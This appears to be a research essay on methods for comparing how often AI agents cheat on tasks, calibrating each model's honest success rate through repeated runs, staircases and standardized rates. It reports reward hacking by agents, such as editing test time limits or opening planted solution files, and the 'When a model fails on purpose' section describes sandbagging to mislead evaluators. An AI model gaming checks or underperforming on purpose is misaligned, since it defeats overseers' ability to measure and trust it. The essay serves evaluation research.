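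Without δ, the result describes a population of agents rather than any one model. When Lee and colleagues compared the predictions with the failure rates of the other agents, the average error ranged from 12.3 to 25.4 percentage points across collections. The error was largest in the collection where the predictor ranked the tasks best, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate values of p. With the harm curve 0.3(1 − p), a 25.4-point error in p changes the implied harm rate by about 7.6 points, which is about half of the 15 percent expected at p = 0.5.

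Predictions can be further off for an individual model. Lee and colleagues picked nine tasks with a predicted failure rate of at least 60 percent and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of them 25 times. It succeeded in 123 of the 225 runs, or 55 percent, with between 2 and 19 successes per task. A success rate above the prediction is not surprising, because they had chosen a strong agent and screened out tasks with faulty tests. But an evaluator could not have used the predictions to identify which of these tasks the model would solve about half the time.

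There is still a reasonable case for prediction, because different groups of agents find largely the same tasks hard. On one collection of 500 tasks, the rank correlation was 0.81 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and 0.92 between older and newer submissions. An evaluator interested in one model could run it on clean versions of some tasks, use the results to fit α and β for that model alone, and predict its results on the rest. However, the public records count any pass as a success, so a task will look easier than it is if the other agents cheated on it.

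### When a model fails on purpose

Every method that relies on the model's own runs assumes that the model is trying. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, AI models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to do so. Suppose a model with the harm curve 0.3(1 − p) has a true p of 0.8 but deliberately fails enough clean runs to lower its score to 50 percent. On the version with the exploit, it stops underperforming and misbehaves in 6 percent of runs. The evaluator compares this with the 15 percent expected at p = 0.5 and concludes that the model is unusually honest under pressure.

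A prediction based mainly on other models is a useful check. If a model does far worse on clean tasks than similar models, and its failures don't follow the usual order of difficulty, the evaluator should look at the runs before trusting the estimate.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect clean task and a model that always tries, a handful of runs gives only a rough value of p. Luo and colleagues report their violation rates with 95 percent Wilson intervals, which also suit p because they behave well with small samples. If a model succeeds in a share m of n runs, the interval is:

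(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The table shows the interval when the model succeeds in exactly half of its runs, and the harm rates at each end of that interval for the two invented curves used earlier. Both curves give a harm rate of 15 percent at p = 0.5.

| Successes | 95% interval for p | Harm rate if h(p) = 0.3(1 − p) | Harm rate if h(p) = 0.6(1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
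| 5 of 10 | 24–76% | 7–23% | 3–35% |
| 15 of 30 | 33–67% | 10–20% | 7–27% |
| 50 of 100 | 40–60% | 12–18% | 10–21% |

With ten runs, two models with identical harm curves could both appear to have p = 0.5 on their tasks even though one misbehaves three times as often as the other. These ranges don't include the sampling error in the harm rate itself. An evaluator would need about 860 runs of a single task to estimate the implied harm rate to within one percentage point on the straight-line curve.

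Ten runs is realistic. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* used ten for each combination of model, game and difficulty. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each task once per condition. A single success is compatible with any p from 21 to 100 percent, so their data can support an average over the 23 tasks but not a value for each one. Even the average is noisy, because a task's result changed between conditions 18.9 percent of the time when they compared runs without cheating. Over 23 tasks, that gives a standard deviation of √(23 × 0.189), or about 2.1 tasks, for the difference between two runs of the suite. Doubling it gives the researchers' allowance of about four tasks either way.

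Independent errors partly cancel when averaged over many tasks. With 40 tasks near p = 0.5 and ten runs of each, the average p is accurate to about 5 percentage points, and the average harm rate implied by the straight-line curve is accurate to about 1.5 points. But this is true only if the evaluator didn't use the same runs to pick the tasks.

### Separate runs for choosing tasks and for measuring p

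Tasks of middling difficulty can be scarce. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, never solved 28, and solved only 21 between two and six times. If an evaluator who wanted tasks near p = 0.5 kept those 21 and discarded most of the others, some of the 21 would probably be there by luck. On new runs, their results would tend to move back towards the average for the whole pool, an effect called regression to the mean.

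Suppose a strong model faces 100 tasks, with a true success rate of 70 percent on 80 of them and 50 percent on the other 20. The evaluator runs each task ten times and keeps those with exactly five successes. On average, about eight of the easier tasks and five of the harder ones qualify. All 13 have an observed success rate of 50 percent, but their true success rates average 63 percent. For a weak model with true success rates of 30 percent on 80 tasks and 50 percent on 20, the same procedure selects tasks whose true success rates average 37 percent.

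If both models have the harm curve 0.3(1 − p), the strong one will misbehave in 11 percent of runs on its selected tasks and the weak one in 19 percent. The evaluator believes both models have an honest success rate of 50 percent on their tasks, so the weak model seems to have a higher propensity to misbehave. Matching was meant to remove this error. Adding more tasks won't fix it, because the selection shifts each model's honest success rate in a consistent direction.

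The evaluator can fix this by running the selected tasks again and estimating p only from the new runs. In this example, the second batch would give averages near 63 and 37 percent, and the evaluator would see that the match had failed. Dropping the tasks whose new results are far from 50 percent and reporting p from the rest would bring back the same bias, so any further selection needs another new batch of runs.

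## Adjusting task difficulty to each model

Once evaluators can estimate p, they can change the task until each model has about the same chance of completing it honestly. Perception researchers already do this with people. In *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026), each participant first did 50 trials in which a visual target became clearer after every error and fainter after three correct responses in a row. These trials were meant to find the contrast at which that person was right about 80 percent of the time. The researchers then kept that contrast fixed while they measured how emotional faces affected attention. People with sharper eyesight got fainter targets, so differences in eyesight were less likely to distort the comparison.

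### The steps in order

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a weak and a strong model on a task where the agent trains a text classifier, and the exploit is a file of leaked test labels. The evaluator first chooses a feature that changes the task's difficulty without changing the exploit, such as the accuracy the classifier must reach. Raising the required accuracy from 84 to 92 percent makes honest success rarer, while the leaked file stays as easy to find and as useful as before.

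Next, the evaluator sets a target for p and a band of acceptable values around it. The width of the band depends on how small a difference in harm the evaluator wants to detect. With a band of 30 to 70 percent, two models that share the harm curve 0.3(1 − p) could have harm rates of 21 and 9 percent. The evaluator here therefore chooses a target of 50 percent and a narrower band of 40 to 60 percent.

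The evaluator searches for the right version using the clean task, without the leaked file. Suppose that in ten runs at each setting, the weak model reaches 84 percent accuracy five times and 88 percent once, while the strong model reaches 88 percent eight times and 92 percent four times. The evaluator fixes the weak model's version at 84 percent and the strong model's at 92 percent, after which the prompt, tools and time limit must also stay the same. The evaluator then confirms p on new clean runs, because the runs that guided the choice tend to put p closer to the target than it really is. If the weak model succeeds in 18 of 40 new runs and the strong one in 22, both are inside the 40 to 60 percent band.

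The evaluator puts the leaked file back and measures harm only after adjusting the difficulty. Suppose the weak model misbehaves in 60 of 600 runs (10 percent) and the strong model in 90 of 600 (15 percent). The strong model seems to have a slightly higher p, so if harm falls as p rises, a closer match would probably widen the gap in harm rates.

The versions have to be final before anyone sees a harm rate. Otherwise, the evaluator could keep adjusting them until the comparison came out as expected.

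Calibration can be expensive. Thaman puts the cost of a run at $5 to $50 for frontier models. Trying four versions ten times each and then confirming the choice with 40 new runs would add $400 to $4,000 per task and model to the cost of measuring harm.

### Staircase rules

The perception study used a staircase, which sets the difficulty of each trial based on the results of earlier ones. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes several rules for doing this. The simplest makes the task one step harder after each success and one step easier after each failure, so the difficulty settles at the level where success and failure are equally likely. With other rules, it settles at levels with different success rates.

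| Rule | Condition at the settling point | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harder after a success, easier after a failure | p = 0.5 | 50% |
| Harder after two successes in a row, easier after any failure | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% |
| Harder after three successes in a row, easier after any failure | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% |
| Harder after four successes in a row, easier after any failure | p⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% |
| Easier after two failures in a row, harder after any success | (1 − p)² = 0.5 | 29.3% |
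| One step harder after a success, three steps easier after a failure | p = 3(1 − p) | 75% |

The first five rules use steps of equal size, so the staircase settles where it is equally likely to move up or down. The last rule uses unequal steps, so the staircase settles where the average movement is zero. *Preferred auditory temporal processing regimes and auditory-motor synchronization* used this rule to find how well people could tell two rates of sound apart.

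Brown (1996), in *Additional rules for the transformed up-down method in psychophysics*, gives rules for target success rates from 50 to 90 percent, about five points apart. Swapping successes and failures in a rule for p turns it into a rule for 1 − p, so the rule for 60 percent can be converted to target 40 percent.

If the staircase's steps are large, many trials land far from the target, but if they are small, it may take a long time to get there. Levitt therefore recommends starting with large steps, shrinking them, and continuing until the staircase has changed direction at least six or eight times. The estimate is the average of the turning points.

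The only assumption these rules require is that the success rate moves in one direction as the level changes. This is reasonable for the contrast of a visual target but less certain for an agent's task, where an extra hint could confuse the model.

A staircase also has to run in sequence, so thirty agent runs of three hours each would take almost four days. An evaluator who chose the levels in advance could do them all at once. For long tasks, batches of runs at preset levels may be more practical, even though more of the runs will be far from the target.

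### Choosing from existing tasks

Instead of building several versions of a task, an evaluator can give each model different tasks from a large pool. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do this to measure ability. They fit the item response model to the results of 102 language models, which gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. To test a new model, they estimate its ability from the answers so far, pick the question that would tell them most about that ability, and repeat. They score each question by its Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen the estimate:

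I = a² × p × (1 − p), where p is the model's predicted chance of answering correctly.

For a given a, this is highest at p = 0.5. A wrong answer therefore usually leads to an easier question and a right answer to a harder one.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on partly trained versions of six models. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another test of the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the method's average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 when they chose questions at random and scored them by accuracy. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places, respectively.

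The same rule would need to change before it could match models for a harm comparison. A question with a = 2 that the model has an 80 percent chance of answering has information of 0.64. One with a = 1 and a 50 percent chance has only 0.25, so the rule would pick the easier question. To equalise p, the evaluator should choose tasks by their predicted p. The tasks in the pool also need similar exploits, or the models will have different opportunities to cheat.

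Choosing tasks by how long they take people is less precise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate on these tasks is near 50 percent, but its p on most of them is not, so its harm rate on them may differ from h(0.5).

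### Is 50 percent the right target?

Levitt points out that the best place to take measurements depends on what one wants to estimate. The usual argument for a 50 percent target is that p(1 − p) peaks there, so each run provides the most information about ability. An evaluator comparing harm rates instead needs enough harmful runs to tell the models apart, and those may be more common at a lower p.

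Take the two invented models from the start, with harm curves 0.2(1 − p) and 0.3(1 − p). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs needed per model is about:

n = 7.84 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)², where h₁ and h₂ are the two harm rates.

| Target p | Harm rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% and 30% | 290 |
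| 0.2 | 16% and 24% | 390 |
| 0.5 | 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 0.8 | 4% and 6% | 1,860 |

With these curves, a 20 percent target needs a little over half as many runs as a 50 percent target. This advantage would disappear if harm peaked at an intermediate p.

A 50 percent target is also the hardest to hit. In the item response model, p changes fastest with difficulty when it is near 50 percent. With a = 1, making a task half a unit easier raises p to 62 percent if it was 50 percent, but only to 29 percent if it was 20 percent. The number of successes in a fixed number of runs also varies most when p is 50 percent.

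The case for 50 percent is stronger if harm matters most at the edge of a model's ability, where honest effort could still succeed. Evaluators can also often reach that target for both weak and strong models. But a single target can't show whether two harm curves cross. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* ran two staircases for each participant, one aimed at detecting 33 percent of faint targets and the other at 66 percent. Testing each model at p = 0.33 and p = 0.66 would reveal a reversal like the one between the invented curves 0.3(1 − p) and 0.6(1 − p)², which cross at p = 0.5.

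### Kezendirane's calibration rounds

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) calibrated a small bookkeeping task for AI agents. The agent has to match four customer orders to delivery records, enter how much of each order arrived, cite the evidence and submit a report. It sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can raise this score dishonestly by removing a required order from the report or marking an order complete without doing the work.

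The original task was too hard for the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Kezendirane tried to make it easier in several rounds and registered the same rule before each one. The rule was to run each version ten times on the clean task and choose the one with an honest success rate closest to 50 percent, provided it had three to seven honest successes. Each new version kept the earlier changes and added another.

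| Version | Change | Llama 8B | Llama 3B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Original task | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| v2a | Clearer descriptions of the tools | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run |
| v2b | One worked example | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run |
| v2c | Three required orders, down from four | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not run |
| v2d | Second worked example | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | not run |

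The first three changes made little difference. The second worked example covered a split shipment and an undelivered order, the most common kinds of failure in the first round. With this example, the 3B model reached four successes and qualified. The 8B model went from two successes, below the band, to eight, above it. Gemini had nine successes on the original task, so it would have needed a harder version.

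Kezendirane's purpose was to test monitors, which are models that read an agent's run and flag misconduct, not to compare how often agents misbehave. In an earlier study, the 8B model had succeeded honestly in only nine of 60 runs, too few to show how often monitors wrongly accuse an agent that has done its work. Any agent that often succeeded and often failed was suitable for testing monitors, so when the 8B model missed the band, Kezendirane used the 3B model instead. Comparing how often the two models misbehaved would have required keeping both and finding a suitable version of the task for each.

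The rule of three to seven successes in ten is lenient. A version with a true p of 20 percent has about a one in three chance of qualifying. If an evaluator tries four such versions, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one will qualify. Still, v2d seems to be a good match for the 3B model, which succeeded honestly in 113 of 300 new runs, or 38 percent, and tried to raise its score dishonestly in 13. Even if it could have completed all 13 honestly, p would be only 42 percent.

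Known exploits appeared in 14 of 60 runs by the 8B model on the original task, and in 4 of 288 submitted runs by the 3B model on v2d. Kezendirane had changed both the model and the task, and does not attribute the drop to either. The results therefore don't show that easier tasks reduce cheating, even though honest success was more common in the second study.

No study published since mid-2025 seems to have calibrated tasks separately for each model to compare harm rates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* used the same five difficulty levels for every model. Roth and colleagues sorted their tasks into easy, medium and hard by how long models took on average to solve them legitimately, so a task had the same label for weak and strong models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) adapts the choice of test items to each model, but it does so to reproduce safety benchmark scores with fewer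 items.

### Adjustments that are too coarse

Some features have no setting that gives an intermediate p. In an exercise for a Harvard course on AI safety, agents had to write a Python function that could sort up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. The students who designed the exercise could make it harder by changing one number in the test file, but an agent could still cheat by editing the limit, storing the sorted lists in advance or tampering with the clock.

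At 0.1 milliseconds, however, the task became impossible for an honest Python program. At longer limits, an agent could usually succeed by calling Python's built-in sorting function, which either meets the limit or doesn't. As the limit tightens, p therefore probably stays near 1 and then drops to 0. Testing more closely spaced limits would help only if the function's running time varied enough for it to pass on some runs and fail on others.

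When a feature is too coarse, combining it with another is safer than mixing two versions of the task. For example, an evaluator could use Kezendirane's second worked example but go back to four orders, then check p again. If a model has p = 0.2 on one version and p = 0.8 on the next, running each half the time gives an average of 50 percent, but this matches only the average p. If the harm curve bends, the model could look worse than another with the same curve just because its versions were further apart.

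### Adjustments that change more than difficulty

Changing the difficulty can also change how an agent understands the task. In the sorting exercise, Claude Opus 4 once raised a limit of 0.01 milliseconds after deciding that it was probably meant to be 10. This counted as a hack, although the model wrote in its reasoning that it was fixing a bug. With a more plausible limit, it would have had no reason to suspect one.

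Wording alone can have a large effect. *CheatBench* (2026) originally asked agents in a chess task to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Cheating fell sharply when the researchers instead asked them to demonstrate chess ability with other players. An evaluator who gives one model clearer instructions to raise its p may therefore also lower its harm rate for reasons other than the higher p. Kezendirane's clearer tool descriptions could have had this effect, particularly since the study's labels can't distinguish deliberate gaming from confusion.

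Difficulty can also change the number of chances to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game. It made the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, harder by adding disks, which lengthens the game. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so going from three disks to five raises it from 7 moves to 31. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of cheating before each move, regardless of how the game was going, it would cheat in about 7 percent of three-disk games and 27 percent of five-disk games.

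This creates a problem when the strong model gets the five-disk version and the weak one the three-disk version. Their values of p may match, but the strong model has over four times as many moves in which to cheat. Where possible, evaluators should adjust difficulty in a way that keeps the length of the work about the same. Even then, a stricter standard may lead an agent to try for longer, so evaluators should compare the number of steps in each model's runs.

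### Too few hard tasks

Evaluators can usually make a task easier for a weak model by adding hints or removing steps, but they may have no tasks hard enough for the strongest models. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, calls even this expanded suite "nearly saturated". In early 2026, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimated that frontier models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

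With so few informative tasks left, the results also depend more on how researchers analyse them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less. An evaluator who used the uncorrected curve to choose tasks for each model would have matched difficulty least accurately for the strongest models.

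METR has since added harder tasks. Its November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such a task is hard enough, but people have to grade it, which makes dozens of calibration runs expensive. In the same update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

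Adaptive selection doesn't solve the shortage. Hofmann and colleagues note that their method assigns about the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the original models could answer. A stronger new model would quickly reach those questions, and their difficulty estimates wouldn't show which ones the model had an even chance of answering.

Evaluators could instead build a hard task out of easy ones. If a strong model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of six independent problems, its chance of solving all six is 53 percent. But it would rarely get stuck on any one problem, so it may be under little pressure to cheat. Similarly, when measuring time horizons, METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

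Impossible tasks remove the need to search for the right difficulty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested six frontier models on problems from ImpossibleBench, where a faulty test rules out honest success, so p = 0 for all six. The instructions prohibited special-casing the tests and let agents stop honestly by writing "ABORT" and explaining why the task could not be completed. The models can be compared equally at p = 0, but the results provide no evidence about tasks that a model has a real chance of solving. Models may also differ in how quickly they notice that the test is wrong.

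If the strong model still has p = 0.8 on the hardest available version, the evaluator can make the task easier for the weak model until its p is also 0.8. In the earlier example, a comparison at this level needs 1,860 runs per model, nearly three times as many as at p = 0.5. It would also miss any difference that appears only when the models are likely to fail.

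## Grouping shared tasks by each model's chance of solving them

Evaluators who can't build a separate version of every task for each model can use the same tasks and compare models only where their chances of honest success are similar. For example, they would group a task that a weak model solves a quarter of the time with a harder task that a strong model solves equally often.

The evaluator first estimates p for every model on every task, using clean runs. The next step is to sort each model's tasks into bands, for example below one third, from one third to two thirds, and above two thirds. A single task can be in the low band for one model and the high band for another. The evaluator then runs the original tasks, with their exploits in place, and works out each model's harm rate in each band. Finally, the evaluator averages the band rates, using the same weights for every model:

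standardized harm rate of model m = Σ w_b × h_mb

Here h_mb is the share of model m's runs in band b that are harmful, and the weights w_b add up to 1. This is direct standardization, the correction that epidemiologists use for age. In an invented example, two models each run 100 tasks once:

| Band of p | A, tasks | A, harm rate | B, tasks | B, harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 30% | 10 | 40% |
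| Middle | 30 | 15% | 30 | 20% |
| High | 10 | 5% | 60 | 5% |
| All tasks, raw | 100 | 23% | 100 | 13% |
| Equal band weights | | 16.7% | | 21.7% |

B misbehaves at least as often as A in every band. Its raw harm rate is lower only because 60 of its tasks are in the high band, where neither model misbehaves much.

The reversal also occurs with death rates. Curtin and Klein, in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* (1995), describe two invented communities. Community B has a higher death rate than community A in all three age groups, but its overall rate is lower, at 40 deaths per 1,000 people against A's 50. This is because 60 percent of A's residents are 65 or older, compared with only 10 percent of B's. If both had the same age mix, the rates would be 52 for B and 42 for A. Curtin and Klein stress that an adjusted rate is artificial and useful only for comparison. Likewise,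 the 21.7 percent for model B doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave on any real workload.

Comparing rates within bands would also help settle whether newer Anthropic models are less inclined to hack or just hack on harder tasks than older models did, a question Gabor and colleagues left open in EvilGenie.

### Weights and bands

An evaluator can base the weights on the task mixes of the models being compared. In the example, pooling the 200 tasks gives weights of 35, 30 and 35 percent, which produce rates of 16.8 percent for A and 21.8 percent for B. The rates are 23 and 30.5 percent with A's own mix, and 10.5 and 13 percent with B's. B has the higher rate each time, but the gap varies from 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

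When a study takes its weights from its own data, its results are hard to compare with another study's. US health agencies had this problem when they adjusted death rates to the populations of different years (1940, 1970 and 1980). *Age Adjustment Using the 2000 Projected U.S. Population* (Klein and Schoenborn, 2001) explains that the health department ended the problem in 1998 by ordering its agencies to use the projected 2000 population. To compare harm rates across studies, evaluators would need to agree on both the bands and the weights.

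Curtin and Klein advise against standardizing when the ranking changes with the weights. They cite death rates among white American men in 1960, which were lower in metropolitan counties than elsewhere before age 40 and higher after. When two models' harm curves cross, the evaluator should report each band's rate separately.

Two models can still differ in their average chance of success within a band. Suppose both have the harm curve 0.3(1 − p), but in the low band the weak model's tasks average p = 0.05 and the strong model's average p = 0.28. Their harm rates in that band will be 28.5 and 21.6 percent, although they behave identically at any given p. Narrower bands reduce this gap, but Klein and Schoenborn point out that a group's rate becomes noisier as its data become sparse.

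The noise can be large even with three bands. If runs are independent, the variance of the standardized rate is:

Σ w_b² × h_mb(1 − h_mb) / n_mb, where n_mb is the number of model m's runs in band b.

In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.7 points for A, 5.8 for B and 6.9 for the difference. The observed difference is 5 points, so the data are compatible with either model being worse. More than half of the variance comes from B's ten low-band tasks. Running those tasks more often would help, but if the exploit is much easier to find in some of them than in others, ten tasks will still be too few.

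With so few harmful runs, the evaluator could instead use indirect standardization, which applies one model's harm rate in each band to the other model's tasks. At A's rates, B's tasks would produce 10.5 harmful runs. B had 13, or 1.24 times as many. This calculation needs B's total number of harmful runs but not its harm rate in each band. However, the ratio depends on B's mix of tasks. If a third model C had a ratio of 1.4 against A, C would not necessarily be worse than B, because C's ratio would be based on a different mix.

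### The regression version

Sorting tasks into bands throws away the differences in p within each band. A logistic regression uses the estimates of p directly:

log-odds of harm = α_m + β_m × log(p / (1 − p)) + u_t

In this equation, p is model m's chance of solving task t honestly. The middle term is zero at p = 0.5, so α_m is the log-odds of harm on an average task that the model solves half the time. The slope β_m, which can differ between models, is negative if the model misbehaves less as p rises. The task effect u_t raises or lowers every model's harm rate on that task, for instance because the exploit is easy or hard to find.

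Suppose the regression gives α = −1.7 and β = −0.6 for model A, and α = −1.4 and β = −0.8 for model B. On an average task, the equation then gives these harm rates:

| p | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 8% |

The curves cross at about p = 0.82. Forcing both models to have the same slope would hide this.

To get a single rate for each model, the evaluator predicts its harm rate at a common set of p values and averages the predictions. *Assignment to Treatment Group on the Basis of a Covariate* (Rubin, 1977) sets out the same steps for comparing a treated group with a control group. It estimates the average outcome in both groups at each value of the covariate, then averages the difference over the relevant population. The predictions should also average over the task effects. If the task effects have a standard deviation of 1, A's harm rate at p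 = 0.5 is about 15 percent on an average task but about 19 percent across all tasks, because tasks with tempting exploits raise the rate more than less tempting ones lower it.

The log-odds are infinite when a model passes all of its clean runs or none of them. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure, so that ten successes in ten runs count as p = 0.95.

Task effects can also make the comparison impossible. Suppose the strong model's log-odds of success are 2 higher than the weak model's on every task, as in the simplest item response model, and its log-odds of harm are 0.5 lower. If the slope is −0.25, the difference in p explains the whole gap in harm, and the models have equal propensity. If the slope is −1, the strong model's log-odds of harm should be 2 lower, so its propensity is 1.5 higher. If the regression allows each task any effect, both slopes fit the data equally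 well.

The usual solution is to treat the task effects as random and unrelated to p, so that the slope can be estimated from the differences between easy and hard tasks. This assumption is more plausible when every task has the same kind of planted exploit. It would be wrong if the harder tasks also had more obvious exploits, because the estimated effect of difficulty would then include harm that the exploits caused.

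### Bands that one model never enters

If a strong model has no tasks in the low band, its standardized rate can't be calculated. The evaluator can drop the band and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the first example, this gives rates of 10 percent for A and 12.5 percent for B. However, the comparison then leaves out the tasks on which both models misbehave most.

A regression will still produce an estimate for the missing band by extending the slope fitted to the other bands. The output doesn't show that the model never attempted tasks in that band, so it is important to count each model's tasks in every band before fitting the regression.

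Results published by Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, suggest how common the problem may be. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes 83.8 percent of version 2.1, which has 89 tasks. If that pass rate equals its average chance of solving a task, p, its expected number of failures is about 14. Each task in the low band adds at least two thirds of an expected failure, so the band can hold at most 21 tasks and probably holds fewer.

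On version 3.0, a much weaker model might have almost no tasks outside the low band, since Fable 5 passes 33.8 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 passes 21.1 percent. Combining the two versions would fill more bands, but the strong model's low-band tasks would come mostly from version 3.0 and the weak model's high-band tasks mostly from version 2.1. Version 3.0 includes tasks such as producing chip designs, formal proofs and music scores, which may offer different chances to cheat than the tasks in version 2.1.

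### Errors in p

Rubin notes that an unreliable covariate causes no bias when it alone determines who gets the treatment. For example, if a school assigns pupils to a class only by their test scores, using those scores as the covariate causes no bias, even if they measure ability poorly. Rubin's point doesn't apply to estimates of p, because a model's behaviour depends on its real chance of success, not on the evaluator's estimate.

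Suppose two models share the harm curve 0.3(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving a task. The weak model has p = 0.2 on 80 percent of the tasks and p = 0.8 on the rest. The strong model has p = 0.8 on 80 percent of the tasks and p = 0.2 on the rest. For each model, the evaluator puts a task in the low band if the model fails most of its clean runs on that task and in the high band otherwise, then gives the two bands equal weight.

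| How the evaluator sorts the tasks | Low band, weak / strong | High band, weak / strong | Standardized rate, weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true p | 24% / 24% | 6% / 6% | 15% / 15% |
| By five clean runs | 23.7% / 20.4% | 9.6% / 6.3% | 16.6% / 13.4% |
| By one clean run | 22.9% / 15% | 15% / 7.1% | 19% / 11% |

The raw harm rates are 20.4 and 9.6 percent. Sorting tasks by one clean run removes only about a quarter of this false gap, and five runs still leave a gap of more than 3 points. The errors also shrink the drop in each model's harm rate from the low band to the high band, which should be 18 points but is only 8 with one clean run.

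This is because a single failure is stronger evidence that a task is hard for the weak model than for the strong one. If the weak model fails its one clean run, the task is almost certainly one of its hard ones, whereas if the strong model fails, there is an even chance that it was unlucky on a task that is easy for it.

An evaluator can correct for this by replacing each result with the expected value of p, given that result and the model's overall record. For the weak model, a failed task gets p = 0.24 and a passed task gets p = 0.5. A task that the strong model failed also gets p = 0.5, so the weak model's passes and the strong model's failures belong at the same point on the curve, and both have a harm rate of 15 percent. The correction is exact here because the harm curve is a straight line. If the curve bends, the evaluator should fit the clean results and the harm results together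 in one statistical model that allows for the uncertainty in p.

### Tasks that differ in kind

Even with perfect estimates of a model's chance of solving each task, tasks grouped by that chance can have little in common. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often language models took shortcuts on hard science and maths questions. The rate was 16 percent on PHYBench, a set of physics problems, and 42 percent on HLE-Math, although PHYBench is among the hardest of the benchmarks. One possible explanation is the answer format, since a whole number is easier to find by guessing and checking than a formula. The paper presents this as a suggestive pattern and doesn't claim that the format caused the difference.

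Suppose that within one band, models took shortcuts on 42 percent of questions whose answers are whole numbers and 16 percent of those whose answers are formulas. If whole-number questions make up 80 percent of one model's band and 20 percent of another's, their rates will be about 37 and 21 percent, even though the models behave identically on each type of question. This can easily happen with a shared suite, because the low band might contain most of the suite for a weak model and only a few unusual tasks for a strong one.

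The evaluator can divide each band by type of task and standardize over both band and type. This quickly produces empty cells, since three bands and four types already make twelve cells. Planting the same exploit in every task removes one source of difference, but the evaluation then measures only that form of misconduct.

### One difficulty label for every model

Most published studies group tasks using the same difficulty labels for every model. These labels help check whether a given model misbehaves more on harder tasks, but they don't match difficulty across models. A task labeled "hard" may have p = 0.1 for one model and p = 0.7 for another, so comparing their harm rates on hard tasks has the same flaw as comparing their raw rates.

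The increase in harm rate from easy to hard tasks isn't comparable across models either. Thaman found that moving from the standard to the hard versions of tasks raised harm rates by more percentage points in models that already had high rates. Those models may be more sensitive to difficulty, but the same result could occur if all models had the same harm rate at any given chance p of solving a task. If that rate is 0.3(1 − p), it rises by 1.2 percentage points for a strong model whose p drops from 0.99 to 0.95 and by 12 points for a weak model whose p drops from 0.7 to 0.3.

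Roth and colleagues built Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gave each task the same difficulty label for every model, based on the average time to a legitimate solution. Of the 89 tasks, 40 were easy (up to five minutes), 27 were medium (five to 15 minutes) and 22 were hard, including any that no model solved. Hacking rose with difficulty on average across five models, in runs whose instructions warned of a possible vulnerability without describing it. They show this trend in a chart but do not break it down by model.

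Solve time is a weak guide to p. A task that only one of the five models can solve counts as easy if that model solves it quickly. Solve time also includes waiting, so a task can count as hard even if an agent solves it reliably. This may be true of compiling a large program and training a text classifier, which are both in the hard class.

One model may also account for much of the trend. With the vague warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files in 52 of 87 runs (59.8 percent). The other four models' rates ranged from 11.8 percent (Kimi K3) to 25 percent (GLM-5.2). Gemini produced 52 of the 113 runs with a hack, so the average could rise with difficulty even if some of the other models' rates did not.

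The published traces would allow a rough grouping by each model's own p. Every model attempted each task once under each of five sets of instructions. The two most explicit sets prohibited opening the solution and test files or reading the folder that contained them. Under these two sets, every model except Gemini hacked in fewer than 5 percent of runs, so an evaluator could use those runs to estimate p for the other four models. But each model has only two such runs per task, so errors in the estimates would leave much of the bias in place.

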